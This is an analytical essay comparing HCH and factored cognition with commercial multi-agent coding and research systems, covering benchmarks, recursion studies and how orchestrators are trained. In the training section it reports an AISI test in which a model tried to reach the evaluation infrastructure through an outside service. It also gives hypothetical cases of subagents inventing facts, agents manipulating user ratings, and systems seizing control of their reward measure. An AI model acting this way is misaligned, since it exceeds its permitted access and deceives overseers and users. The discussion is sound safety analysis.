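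The same actions can produce a tree close to strong HCH or something more like an agent team. If each agent only starts helpers, waits for them and asks them follow-up questions, the run has no side channels apart from shared tools. Whether agents keep to this pattern depends on the model's choices and the developer's instructions, so the documentation alone can't show which structure a run will have.

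### Looking at the whole tree

Reflection is Ought's name for the command that turns the whole tree into data that other workers can inspect. If the data also covers the questions higher up the tree, reflection can replace some messages. In Ought's example, a worker who doesn't know which unit would be most useful can have another worker look at the parent's goal instead of asking the parent.

OpenAI's list_agents returns much less. It shows an agent the latest task each of the others received, but not their answers or how they reached them. This may be enough for the agent to notice that two others are researching the same computer chip shortage, or that its own task has already appeared further up. The list changes while the agents work, so two agents that check it a minute apart may draw different conclusions.

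Claude Code comes closer to full reflection by accident, since an agent with permission to read the folder of saved subagent transcripts could presumably study them. OpenAI's separate interface for agent sessions also keeps each subagent's history and lets a developer find out which agent ran a given command. That helps a person check the run, but it isn't a tool for the agents.

Ought doubted that reflection would be easy to use. Understanding a large computation through workers who each see a small part is difficult for the same reasons as the original problem. If the 155 subagents in the three-layer tree described earlier each produced 50,000 tokens, the transcripts would total 7.75 million tokens. That is several times what one agent can read at once, so inspecting them would require another tree of agents.

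### Memory that outlasts a task

A Claude Code subagent can also keep a folder of notes between conversations, if the user adds a memory setting to its definition. The subagent starts each task with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file, whichever is shorter. Anthropic recommends keeping the notes with the project, where a team can share them through version control.

In HCH, the same question always gets the same answer. With memory, the answer also depends on the notes Nₜ that exist at time t:

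answer = H(Q, Nₜ)

A reviewer subagent might check a prototype and record that the team accepts passwords in its configuration files. A month later, another lead agent asks the same type of reviewer to check a configuration file that is about to go live. The reviewer may let a password through because of a note that this lead has never seen. A project's fixed instruction files also affect every answer, but subagents don't normally rewrite those files as a by-product of their work.

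Notes in memory let knowledge build up over many short runs, which HCH does not allow. This addresses cousin_it's objection that nobody with one day to think can learn calculus. In a related idea from Ought, a workspace persists after the worker has replied, and other workers can improve it later. If its answer changes, the system marks the parent's workspace as stale so that a worker there reconsiders the result. Claude Code's memory has no such link, so when the notes turn out to be wrong, nothing prompts anyone to revisit the reviews that relied on them.

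### Two subagents and one function

Shared files cause trouble even when agents never message each other. For example, an online shop might have a function, total(order), that returns the price of an order in euros, such as 12.50. A lead agent asks subagent A to fix rounding errors on invoices and subagent B to build a refund page. The invoices and the refund page both use total(order).

By default, both work in the same folder, and the following can happen:

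1. B reads the function and sees that it returns euros.
2. A changes the function to return whole cents, because that avoids rounding errors, and updates the invoice page to match.
3. B finishes the refund page, which still treats the number as euros.

A customer who paid €12.50 would now get €1,250 back. If B tests the page after step 2, it sees the wrong amount but not the reason. It might convert cents to euros on the refund page, which would work, or change the function back to euros, which would break the invoices after A has checked them. If B runs its tests before step 2, they pass and the error stays.

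The two subagents edited different files, in line with Anthropic's advice to give each teammate its own set. The problem is that B's file depends on one of A's. OpenAI's agent sessions carry the same risk, since subagents share the lead's file system and OpenAI leaves agents that edit the same files to coordinate their changes.

Claude Code can instead give each subagent a Git worktree, a separate folder with its own files and its own branch of the project. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, as of September 2026, explains that Claude Code then blocks attempts to edit the main copy. A and B start from the same version, S₀, and neither sees the other's changes:

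A's result = H(fix the invoices, S₀)

B's result = H(build the refund page, S₀)

Both sets of tests pass. The conflict appears only when somebody merges the two branches, and even then Git may not report it. Git stops a merge when two branches change the same or neighbouring lines, but A changed the function and the invoice page while B changed the refund page. Git therefore merges the branches without reporting a conflict, and the merged shop refunds €1,250. To catch this, the lead has to rerun the tests on the merged version, and at least one test has to check the amount of a refund.

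Worktrees still bring the process closer to HCH. Each result depends on a task and a fixed starting point, not on which agent saved a file first, and the parent is again responsible for reconciling the results. Git also suits this because the contents of a saved version never change, which is what Ought wanted from a pointer to data.

By default, a worktree starts from the project's main branch, so a subagent may not have changes that the lead has made on another branch. A setting makes worktrees start from the lead's latest saved version instead. Worktrees separate only files, so A and B can still interfere with each other if they use the same test database.

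### Pointers that work only once

Unlike a project in Git, a live customer database can't be copied, and a sent email can't be taken back. Ought therefore couldn't treat the outside world like an agent whose earlier states remain available, and proposed a different kind of pointer, written &1, which no one can copy. A worker who passes &1 to another worker loses access to it. Sending a message to &1 uses it up, and the reply comes with a new pointer, &2, for the next message.

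In the shop example, the lead would hold &1 for the project and pass it to A. A reads the function, which uses up &1 and returns &2. Changing the function then returns &3, and updating the invoices returns &4. A returns &4 with its answer, and the lead passes &4 to B. B reads the function, sees that amounts are in cents, and writes the refund page correctly.

Every change now passes through the parent, so there is no side channel, but B can't begin until A has finished. Claude Code's lock on the task list is similar but weaker, because it controls who may take a task but not who may change what the task depends on. OpenAI's advice to use a single agent when several would compete for the same changeable resource is closer in effect to routing every change through the parent.

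Ought's other proposal lets the system take one step in the world at a time. After each step, the entire tree runs again on a new top-level question that contains a pointer to everything observed so far. A job with 200 edits would need 200 runs, so this is practical only if the system can reuse the parts of the tree that the latest observation doesn't affect.

### Whether an isolated worker can speak up

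One argument against factored cognition is that isolation prevents people from contributing knowledge when it becomes relevant. Someone at a meeting may say nothing for an hour, until a colleague suggests an idea and they can explain why it failed when they tried it last week. In factored cognition, they would have given their report at the start and left before the idea came up.

The argument also applies to how a single person thinks. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac because they will remember, when a file path comes up, that paths are an exception. If thinking generally works like this, splitting it into separate questions removes the background knowledge needed to notice exceptions.

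This is an analogy, not an experimental result, and it applies unevenly to trees of language models. Every node already has general knowledge, such as how Windows file paths work, just as every copy of Hugh does. The argument is much stronger for information that one agent finds during the run. For example, only A has the information that the function now returns cents, and B needs it.

Strong HCH partly solves this problem. Hugh, the parent, is still there after A finishes, so he can read A's report and mention the cents when he asks B for the refund page. If the report leaves them out, he can use the pointer to A's final state to ask whether anything there matters for refunds, but only if he thinks to do so.

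Messages between siblings let A speak up unprompted, but A still has to realise that B needs the information. At a meeting, everyone hears the suggestion that prompts someone to interrupt, whereas a teammate in Claude Code sees the task list and the messages it receives, but not the others' work as it happens. A could send every change to everyone, but Claude Code requires a separate message for each recipient, so one update from each agent to all the others takes 20 messages with five agents and 380 with 20. Each message takes up space in an agent's context, and Anthropic found that agents in an early version of Research distracted each other with too many updates.

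Anthropic warns that agent teams use significantly more tokens than a single session and take effort to coordinate. It suggests starting with three to five teammates, and says that three focused teammates often do better than five scattered ones. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete on the shared list, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. In HCH, the arrival of an answer is enough to show that the work is done.

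OpenAI similarly warns that subagents can increase token use and may help less when the work follows a single chain of reasoning or requires frequent changes to something the agents share. Both companies recommend dividing work into independent tasks even where agents can message each other, which means they advise giving one agent the work that would benefit most from interruptions.

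## What performance gains come from decomposition

The companies' advice to divide work into independent tasks assumes that dividing it is worth the cost. HCH depends on a stronger hope, that a tree of limited workers can solve problems no single worker could. To test that hope fairly, a single agent needs the same resources as the tree. Let S(B) be the accuracy of one agent that may use B tokens, and T(B) the accuracy of a tree whose agents use B tokens between them. The gain from dividing the work is then

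T(B) − S(B)

Many reported gains are really T(B) − S(b), where b is much smaller than B.

A tree of agents can outperform a single agent for reasons that have little to do with HCH. The tree may simply do more work, which can be tested by giving the single agent an equal token budget. It may also hold more text across its several context windows, which can be tested by letting the single agent keep material in files or summarise as it goes. If the tree still performs better, the division into sub-questions is probably responsible, and HCH predicts a further gain when the subagents can delegate too.

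### Anthropic's figures from 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that its research system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. Anthropic didn't publish the two scores, but the figure is probably a relative gain. For example, if the single agent scored 40%, the multi-agent system would have scored about 76%.

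The comparison did not control for the number of tokens used. In Anthropic's usage data, agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as an ordinary agent. Anthropic explained that using several agents helps mainly by ensuring that enough tokens are used on a hard task.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%.

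Variance measures how much scores differ from one another, so token use predicts most of the differences. The percentage also depends on how widely token use varied in the sample, so a high percentage doesn't mean the system's design contributed little. Suppose half the runs use one agent and half use several, and using several adds 10 points at any token budget. Each run is then 5 points above or below the midpoint, which contributes a variance of 25. If differences in token use independently shift scores by a standard deviation of 20 points, they contribute a variance of 400, and tokens explain 400/425, or 94%, of the total. If that standard deviation is only 5 points, tokens explain 50%, though using several agents still adds 10 points.

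The percentage can also overstate the effect of tokens. Multi-agent runs usually use more tokens, so an improvement that came from the design may be attributed to token use. A correlation also doesn't establish that a single agent would have scored higher with a larger token budget.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and prompts. A 2026 revision covers six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. In the design closest to a commercial product, an orchestrator hands out work over several rounds and checks what comes back. The scores below are averages over eight or nine models, all released by 2025:

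| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

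Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was a loss of 0.3%.

The runs suggest why the finance and crafting results differed so much. In the finance task, separate subagents could read regulatory news, read company filings and examine the effect on operations, while a single agent working through the same sources in order didn't read any of them deeply enough. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory.

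The PlanCraft losses show that current models can split a task that has no useful parts, and that doing so can greatly reduce performance. The losses don't count against HCH in principle, because Hugh can always answer a question himself, so the best possible tree is never worse than the best single agent with the same budget.

The budgets seem only loosely matched, though Kim and colleagues describe them as matched. They equalised the maximum number of steps and report equal reasoning tokens, but teams with an orchestrator took 3.8 times as many turns as single agents and had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. The finance gain may therefore partly reflect extra work. The losses are more convincing, because the teams did worse despite taking more turns.

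Teams of agents tended to help only where a single agent succeeded on less than about 45% of tasks. This is a rough rule because it rests on only six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues found that the statistical support weakened when they accounted for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench doesn't fit the rule well, since a single agent scored only 34.4% there and using an orchestrator still lowered the score.

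A smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus tested whether the nodes should be identical. Orchestrated teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. This favours HCH's identical nodes only slightly, because replacing a strong model with a weak one should lower scores anyway. When only one role could have the strong model, teams scored higher with it in the subagents than in the orchestrator. Anthropic did the reverse, using Opus as the orchestrator and Sonnet for the subagents.

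Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. In web development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total use kept growing. A pure tree should scale better than most of these teams because each helper messages only its parent.

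### Comparisons with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, capped the number of thinking tokens, the ones a model generates while working towards its answer. Their questions require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. The single agent got the whole allowance, and each team had to share it. In one team design, a planner splits the question into roughly independent sub-tasks, workers solve them in parallel, and another agent combines the results, which is much like one layer of HCH. The averages over four models and two sets of questions were:

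| Thinking-token cap | Single agent | Parallel sub-tasks | Best of five team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.3% |

At 100 tokens, neither approach produced useful reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the highest average. It also used fewer thinking tokens than the teams, so if the comparison favored either side, it favored the teams.

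Tran and Kiela explain this with information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of C. Messages made from C can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A perfect reader of C can therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of M. But the argument leaves out the work of reaching the answer. The question "What is 351 × 5019?" already determines its answer, so no message from a helper could add information in this sense, but a worker with 15 minutes may still need the help. The argument also assumes that the messages contain only what the single agent could already see. A research subagent that opens a new web page adds information the single agent did not have. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools, so they could not do this.

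Real models use their input imperfectly, so a team of agents can sometimes do better than a single agent. Using one model and a cap of 1,000 tokens, Tran and Kiela replaced part of the input with random words. The single agent did better when 30% of the input was replaced, but a team that worked through the question in steps did clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics never put the team ahead. These results support splitting up badly corrupted material more than material that is merely long.

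The two approaches also made different mistakes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the step-by-step team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent had missed but sometimes led it away from the question.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine earlier studies and found that many had compared a team with a single attempt by one model. The difference in cost can be large. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' previous answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

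k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as answers (r = 0.5), k is 10 + 10 = 20. A comparison with one attempt is therefore a comparison of 20 with 1.

In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than a single model given several attempts or a matched budget. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, single attempts averaged 67.0%, five-agent debates 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%. The debate began with five such answers, so voting on them without debate would have used less computation and scored higher.

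Most of this evidence is about debate, where all the agents start with the same question and information. Subagents that research different companies each have information the others lack, but even that doesn't guarantee a gain. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent different evidence and had them debate a question with four possible answers, the agents did worse than random guessing.

### How the teams fail

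Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) identified 14 types of failure, which Kim and colleagues summarise as falling into three groups: poor specification of the task, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Earlier examples fit these groups fairly well. Anthropic's request about the semiconductor shortage was poorly specified, the two subagents that disagreed about euros and cents were misaligned, and the security audit that silently dropped empty reports lacked verification.

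Kim and colleagues found that single agents failed to use something established earlier at a rate of 16 to 25%, compared with 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. Those teams had coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8%. The rate rose to 12.4% when the subagents could also message each other, which supports HCH's rule that answers should go only to whoever asked.

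Teams also did better when an orchestrator judged the agents' answers. They succeeded on 46.3% of tasks, compared with 37.0% for teams whose outputs were simply joined together and 46.6% for single agents. Overall, teams failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. Kim and colleagues also report that the unchecked teams amplified errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate from the text of the runs and doesn't mean those teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

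Developers have since worked on all three groups of problems. Anthropic's four-part delegation messages make tasks more specific, separate worktrees stop subagents from overwriting each other's files, and Claude Code's research workflow has agents try to refute claims. These changes show which problems developers noticed, but not how often those problems still occur.

### Models that call themselves

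*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports the closest experimental test of HCH's recursion. The method stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model receives only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call a model on each piece.

One of the tests, OOLONG, contains a long list of questions and asks, for example, which type of question is most common. A program for this could be:

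```
labels = empty list
for each block of 100 lines in the prompt:
    ask a model: "What type is each of these questions?"
    add its reply to labels
return the most common label
```

At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, which have no programming environment. From depth 2 on, the called models can have environments of their own and make further calls, so only these depths test HCH's idea that helpers can consult helpers of their own. The results of a revised version from 2026, with GPT-5 at the top, were:

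| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | Code questions | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.0 | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 88.0 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 91.3 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 92.0 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The BrowseComp-Plus prompts contained 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens. Nearly all the improvement came at depth 0, from searching the text with code. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 with the text in a file. More room for context is enough to explain the improvement.

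OOLONG-Pairs prompts have about 32,000 tokens and fit easily into the context window, but the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, and 1,000 entries form 499,500 pairs. Each extra layer of recursion raised the score, while OpenCode with a file scored only 4.8. The average cost per query was $0.69 at depth 0, $0.33 at depth 1, and $0.39 at depth 3. This is the study's best evidence for recursion, but it is limited because the test has just 20 queries. The sub-calls also went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so similar costs don't imply similar numbers of tokens.

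Greater depth helped a second model, Qwen3-Coder, less reliably. Going from depth 1 to depth 3 raised its BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7 to 68.7 but lowered its OOLONG score from 48.0 to 32.0 and barely changed its OOLONG-Pairs score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to errors in the model's code, which recur in more places in deeper trees.

Two follow-up studies cast more doubt on the benefit of decomposition. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, 2026) reran three of the original tests. With GPT-5, switching off the sub-calls raised the score on code questions from 59.5 to 65.2 and on BrowseComp-Plus from 86.0 to 89.7, and lowered it slightly on OOLONG. The original study found small gains from sub-calls on the first two. The disagreement isn't surprising, because the code test has only 50 questions, so a 4-point difference amounts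 to two questions.

Alizadeh and colleagues got larger improvements by having the model write eight programs and choosing among them based on agreement between their answers, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. This raised GPT-5 to 74.1 on code questions and 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus without any sub-calls. On OOLONG, where the model has to interpret almost every line, the version with sub-calls still did better, scoring 65.5 against 60.7 without them.

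The other follow-up, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), tested recursion depths 1 and 2 with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Depth 2 never beat depth 1. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 without recursion, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek's time to find one phrase in a long text rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 at depth 2. In one run, DeepSeek had to find the "magic numbers" in a text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, as if a helper had received the question without the text. Each condition had only 20 samples, and DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG without recursion was largely due to formatting, so its apparent jump to 42.1 at depth 1 is weak evidence that recursion helps.

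Zhang and colleagues also tested long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with depth 1, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematics problems, the score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% without the hints and rose to 32.0% with them. Knowing how to split a problem evidently mattered a lot, and here people supplied much of that knowledge. The chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% even without hints, but being able to run code may explain much of that gain.

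### Why isolated sub-questions may help a model learn

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that recursion saves context only if the depth can grow with the problem. With a fixed number of layers, a recursive model can solve no more problems than a single agent that periodically summarises its work in a context of similar size. Claude Code has a fixed limit of three layers and Codex has a fixed limit of one, so in theory neither can solve a class of problems that an agent working like Ought's relay cannot. They may still be faster or more reliable. The theorem describes what happens as problems grow without limit, and it does not account for files, where even a single agent can keep notes.

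Its experiments suggest a different benefit, which is that separate contexts help a model carry out searches longer than those it was trained on. Three small models learned to reproduce the search of a program that solves Go positions on a 4×4 board. They had the same size and training examples, but the first kept its whole search in context, the second could erase and summarise parts of it, and the third opened a separate context for each position. On searches longer than those in training, the first model reproduced the full search correctly in 1.0% of cases, the second in 5.6% and the third in 38.5%.

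*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 6, and adds 1 to get 7. A model that sees the full working may learn to do each step, or it may learn a shortcut that happens to work on the training examples, such as copying a number from a certain place in the text. A model that sees only "square(4)" can't use such a shortcut.

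In symbols, let x be the full text and Π(x) the part that belongs to the current sub-question. The right rule has the form

f(x) = g(Π(x))

so the answer stays the same when the surrounding text changes. The proof assumes a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its training examples. If a shortcut over the full text is simpler than any rule that uses only the sub-question, the learner picks the shortcut and will answer a familiar sub-question wrongly in some other setting.

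Yang and colleagues show that isolating contexts makes little difference on new problems like those in training, since both kinds of model almost always solved them. On problems whose working was one and a half to two times as long as any in training, the model with isolated contexts was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the model with the full context and about 10% for guessing a digit.

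This is a good argument for self-contained questions, and forks would lose the benefit. It applies to commercial agents only with some caution, because the models were tiny, their training used isolated contexts from the start, and the examples already contained a correct division into sub-questions. A commercial orchestrator has to find that division itself, and a subagent with a clean context may run on a model that learned shortcuts in training without isolated contexts.

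### What would count as evidence for recursion

Extra work could account for Anthropic's 90.2% gain, and more room for context accounts for nearly all of the BrowseComp-Plus gain. The finance result is better evidence that dividing a task can help, but it required only one layer of subagents. OOLONG-Pairs and the Go experiment come closest to showing a benefit from recursion itself. In both, the sub-questions are small, similar to one another and easy to state, like those in Ought's multiplication example. These results therefore provide little evidence about problems where finding the right sub-question is the hard part.

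A more decisive experiment would use the same model at every node, vary the depth, and count all tokens. It would also give the single agent files and a way to summarise. The tasks should be ones where extra tokens no longer help a single agent, because HCH is meant to keep additional work useful after one worker has reached their limit, not to reduce the work needed for an answer.

Tran and Kiela's figures provide a rough version of this test. When the budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens, the single agent improved by 0.8 points, while the team that worked on parallel sub-tasks improved by 3.0. We would expect this pattern from HCH, but the team had only one layer of workers and still scored 2.7 points lower than the single agent at 10,000 tokens.

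## How the agents are trained, and what that does to HCH's safety argument

A tree of agents that scores no higher than a single agent could still be worth building if people had better reasons to trust it. HCH was meant to provide such reasons. They depend on whether each node does what a careful human would do or approve (the fifth test question), which depends largely on how developers train the models.

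### The safety argument

The case for trusting a model trained towards HCH runs roughly as follows:

1. Each node does a small task in the way a careful human would.
2. The nodes communicate in ways people can follow, so a harmful plan can't easily build up between them unnoticed.
3. A model that learns to imitate the whole tree inherits its good behaviour.

Amplification and distillation would build such a model gradually, by training a model X to predict the answers a person H gives with help from copies of X. Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model, H′, on records of H's sub-questions and final answers. H′ then works with copies of X, in H's place, to produce most of X's training data.

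X starts by answering at random, so at first H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns those answers. H can then divide slightly harder questions into parts that X can handle, and X learns the results of that too. If Xₙ is the model after n rounds, then

Xₙ₊₁ ≈ the answers of H with access to Xₙ

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification. H′ needs few examples because it learns only to divide questions and combine answers. In the experiments, the hand-coded stand-in for H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

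The safety argument is an induction over these rounds. If Xₙ is trustworthy and H uses its answers carefully, the team is trustworthy. If Xₙ₊₁ copies the team accurately, it is trustworthy too. Training uses no outside score, and the standard for a good answer comes entirely from how H combines the parts. Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid outside scores because a strong optimiser can exploit them. For example, an agent that maximises user satisfaction might make its results look better than they are or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

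The induction depends on how accurately the model imitates the team. In the experiments, X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. A model could also match the team on the training questions but behave differently on others. The 2020 overview therefore combines the method with "intermittent oversight", in which H and copies of the model also inspect the model during training.

### Predicting a person or earning their approval

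Nodes behave differently in HCHᴾ and max-HCHᴬ. Suppose a node has to decide whether a login check is secure. In HCHᴾ, it gives the answer that a careful programmer with helpers would give, which may be "I can't tell". In max-HCHᴬ, it gives the answer that programmer would rate most highly. If the check has a hole that the programmer can't find, a confident "yes" might get the best rating.

In max-HCHᴬ, the programmer's protection is being able to consult the system before giving a rating, for instance by having another copy look for flaws. This works as long as the programmer and their helpers are better at finding flaws than the learner is at hiding them. HCHᴾ does not depend on that advantage, though Christiano was unsure whether either system would keep reflecting the human's judgement.

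Language models start out fairly close to HCHᴾ, because they first learn to predict mostly human-written text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. This can still fit the original plan, depending on where the reward comes from. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would also use a reward, but one learned from the judgements of H and H's helpers.

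### A trained orchestrator

The most detailed public account of training a model to delegate is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot. K2.5's Agent Swarm feature can direct up to 100 subagents through up to 1,500 steps, according to Moonshot's Kimi product site.

During this training, only the orchestrator learns. The subagents run on fixed versions of the model saved at earlier points, and Moonshot begins with small subagents before moving to larger ones. Moonshot wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources, but the prompts don't tell the model to delegate. The reward for a run is

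r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final result. The term r_parallel rewards starting subagents, because without this incentive an orchestrator can learn to do everything itself. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The term r_finish therefore rewards completed sub-tasks. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end the reward depends only on r_perf.

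Moonshot also limits the length of each run in an unusual way. It counts the orchestrator's own steps plus, for each batch of subagents, the steps of the slowest one:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose a task has three sub-questions that take 10 steps each. If the orchestrator sends them out together, the run uses 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. If it reads each answer before writing the next question, the run uses 3 × 11 = 33, though the total work is almost the same. The limit therefore favours orchestrators that write their questions in advance, whereas H in amplification can react to each answer.

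Moonshot trains the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed, whereas in amplification H sets the standard and the helpers learn. Moonshot does this because a final answer can be correct even when some subagents worked badly, or wrong even when some worked well. Training the subagents on that answer would reward some of them for bad work.

Other research systems train the helper instead. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes QAgent, a search subagent that is trained while the main model stays fixed. In the second stage of training, QAgent gets a reward of 1 if the main model answers correctly from the documents QAgent found, and 0 otherwise. Training the helper is closer to amplification, but the reward still comes from an answer key.

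Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed much less. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed public material up to May 2026 and found that it describes how Claude Code and Codex organise their agents, but not whether either company trains models to coordinate. Only one of the 84 works in Zhang's collection explicitly estimated how much difference an individual message between agents made. Even that method values a message for its effect on the outcome, though a person might still object to what the message asks for.

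### What a reward for the result leaves out

Suppose an orchestrator late in Moonshot's training asks three subagents to each find the directors of one company. In one run, each subagent consults its company's own page. In another, one subagent can't open the page and fills in the names from memory, and they happen to be right. Both runs get the same reward. Only the orchestrator learns from the reward, and it learns that accepting an unsupported list works.

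The reward can also be higher for the worse method. Suppose one orchestrator checks its findings, answers correctly in 90% of runs and otherwise admits that it couldn't find the names. Another skips the checks to run more searches and answers correctly in 92% of runs, but invents names in the other 8%. A reward that counts only correct answers gives the second a higher score, even though many users would prefer the first.

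Under process-based training, a supervisor could reject the invented names or the decision to skip a check regardless of the final score, and outcome-based training removes that assurance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw an extreme example of an unacceptable step during a test of hacking skills that was misconfigured and impossible to solve. According to AISI, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The incident shows how far a model may go to complete a task, and a reward for completing the task would do nothing to discourage this behaviour. However, the incident doesn't establish that rewards for results caused it.

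Ought puts process-based and outcome-based systems at opposite ends of a spectrum, and K2.5 isn't quite at the outcome end. For general-purpose tasks, Moonshot has other models grade K2.5's work for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and following instructions. This is somewhat like max-HCHᴬ, because the reward comes from a judgement rather than an answer key. But the judge is a model applying Moonshot's criteria, whereas max-HCHᴬ relies on a careful human with helpers.

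Delegation makes process-based training easier in one respect. The orchestrator has to write down its sub-questions and the subagents their answers, so a developer could pay people to grade a sample of both. Christiano wrote in 2023 that a supervisor who judges proposed steps may reject good ones because the model understands their consequences better, and the system then falls behind its competitors. Judging results avoids that problem, but a sufficiently capable system could earn the highest reward by seizing control of whatever measures the results. He thought neither problem was serious for the models of the time, and that process-based feedback could still compete in most domains, though the gap between the two approaches might grow quickly.

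### Whether anyone distils a team of agents

To distil a product like Research, a developer would collect users' questions and the lead agent's final reports, then train a model to write such reports directly. The new model could serve as lead and subagent in the next round.

No developer appears to have described distilling agent teams. Moonshot's account of K2.5's fine-tuning data lists answers from two earlier Kimi models and from in-house expert models, along with human annotation, but no output from Agent Swarm. The closest practice it describes is fine-tuning the model on its own reinforcement learning runs from visual tasks, but it doesn't describe those runs as the work of a team. Companies publish little about their training data, so some may be distilling agent teams without having announced it.

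Distillation alone would not make a product safe. The new model would learn the team's bad habits along with its good ones, including any that came from rewards for results. It would also be harder to inspect, because it could answer without writing the delegation messages that people might otherwise read. Christiano and colleagues could accept this loss because their plan put a careful human, or a close imitation of one, in charge of the team that produced the training data.

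### The case for understandable parts

An agent might be safer if its abilities come from many small steps that people can follow, even without distillation or careful imitation. Christiano argued along these lines in 2023, saying that language models were most useful when they wrote out their reasoning, divided tasks in simple ways and used tools built for people. He expected the gap between these methods and a model's snap judgements to grow, and gave a 50% chance that dividing tasks among separate contexts would help about as much as written reasoning did. He guessed that optimising whole systems end to end would add little, and that models trained this way would still use steps that at least looked comprehensible.

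If he was right, developers who want more capable agents have a reason to build them from parts that people can check. One critic saw little sign of this, replying that code-writing models already produced whole solutions at once, in a way that seemed alien to a human programmer. The critic expected these models to do more of their reasoning outside the text as they improved.

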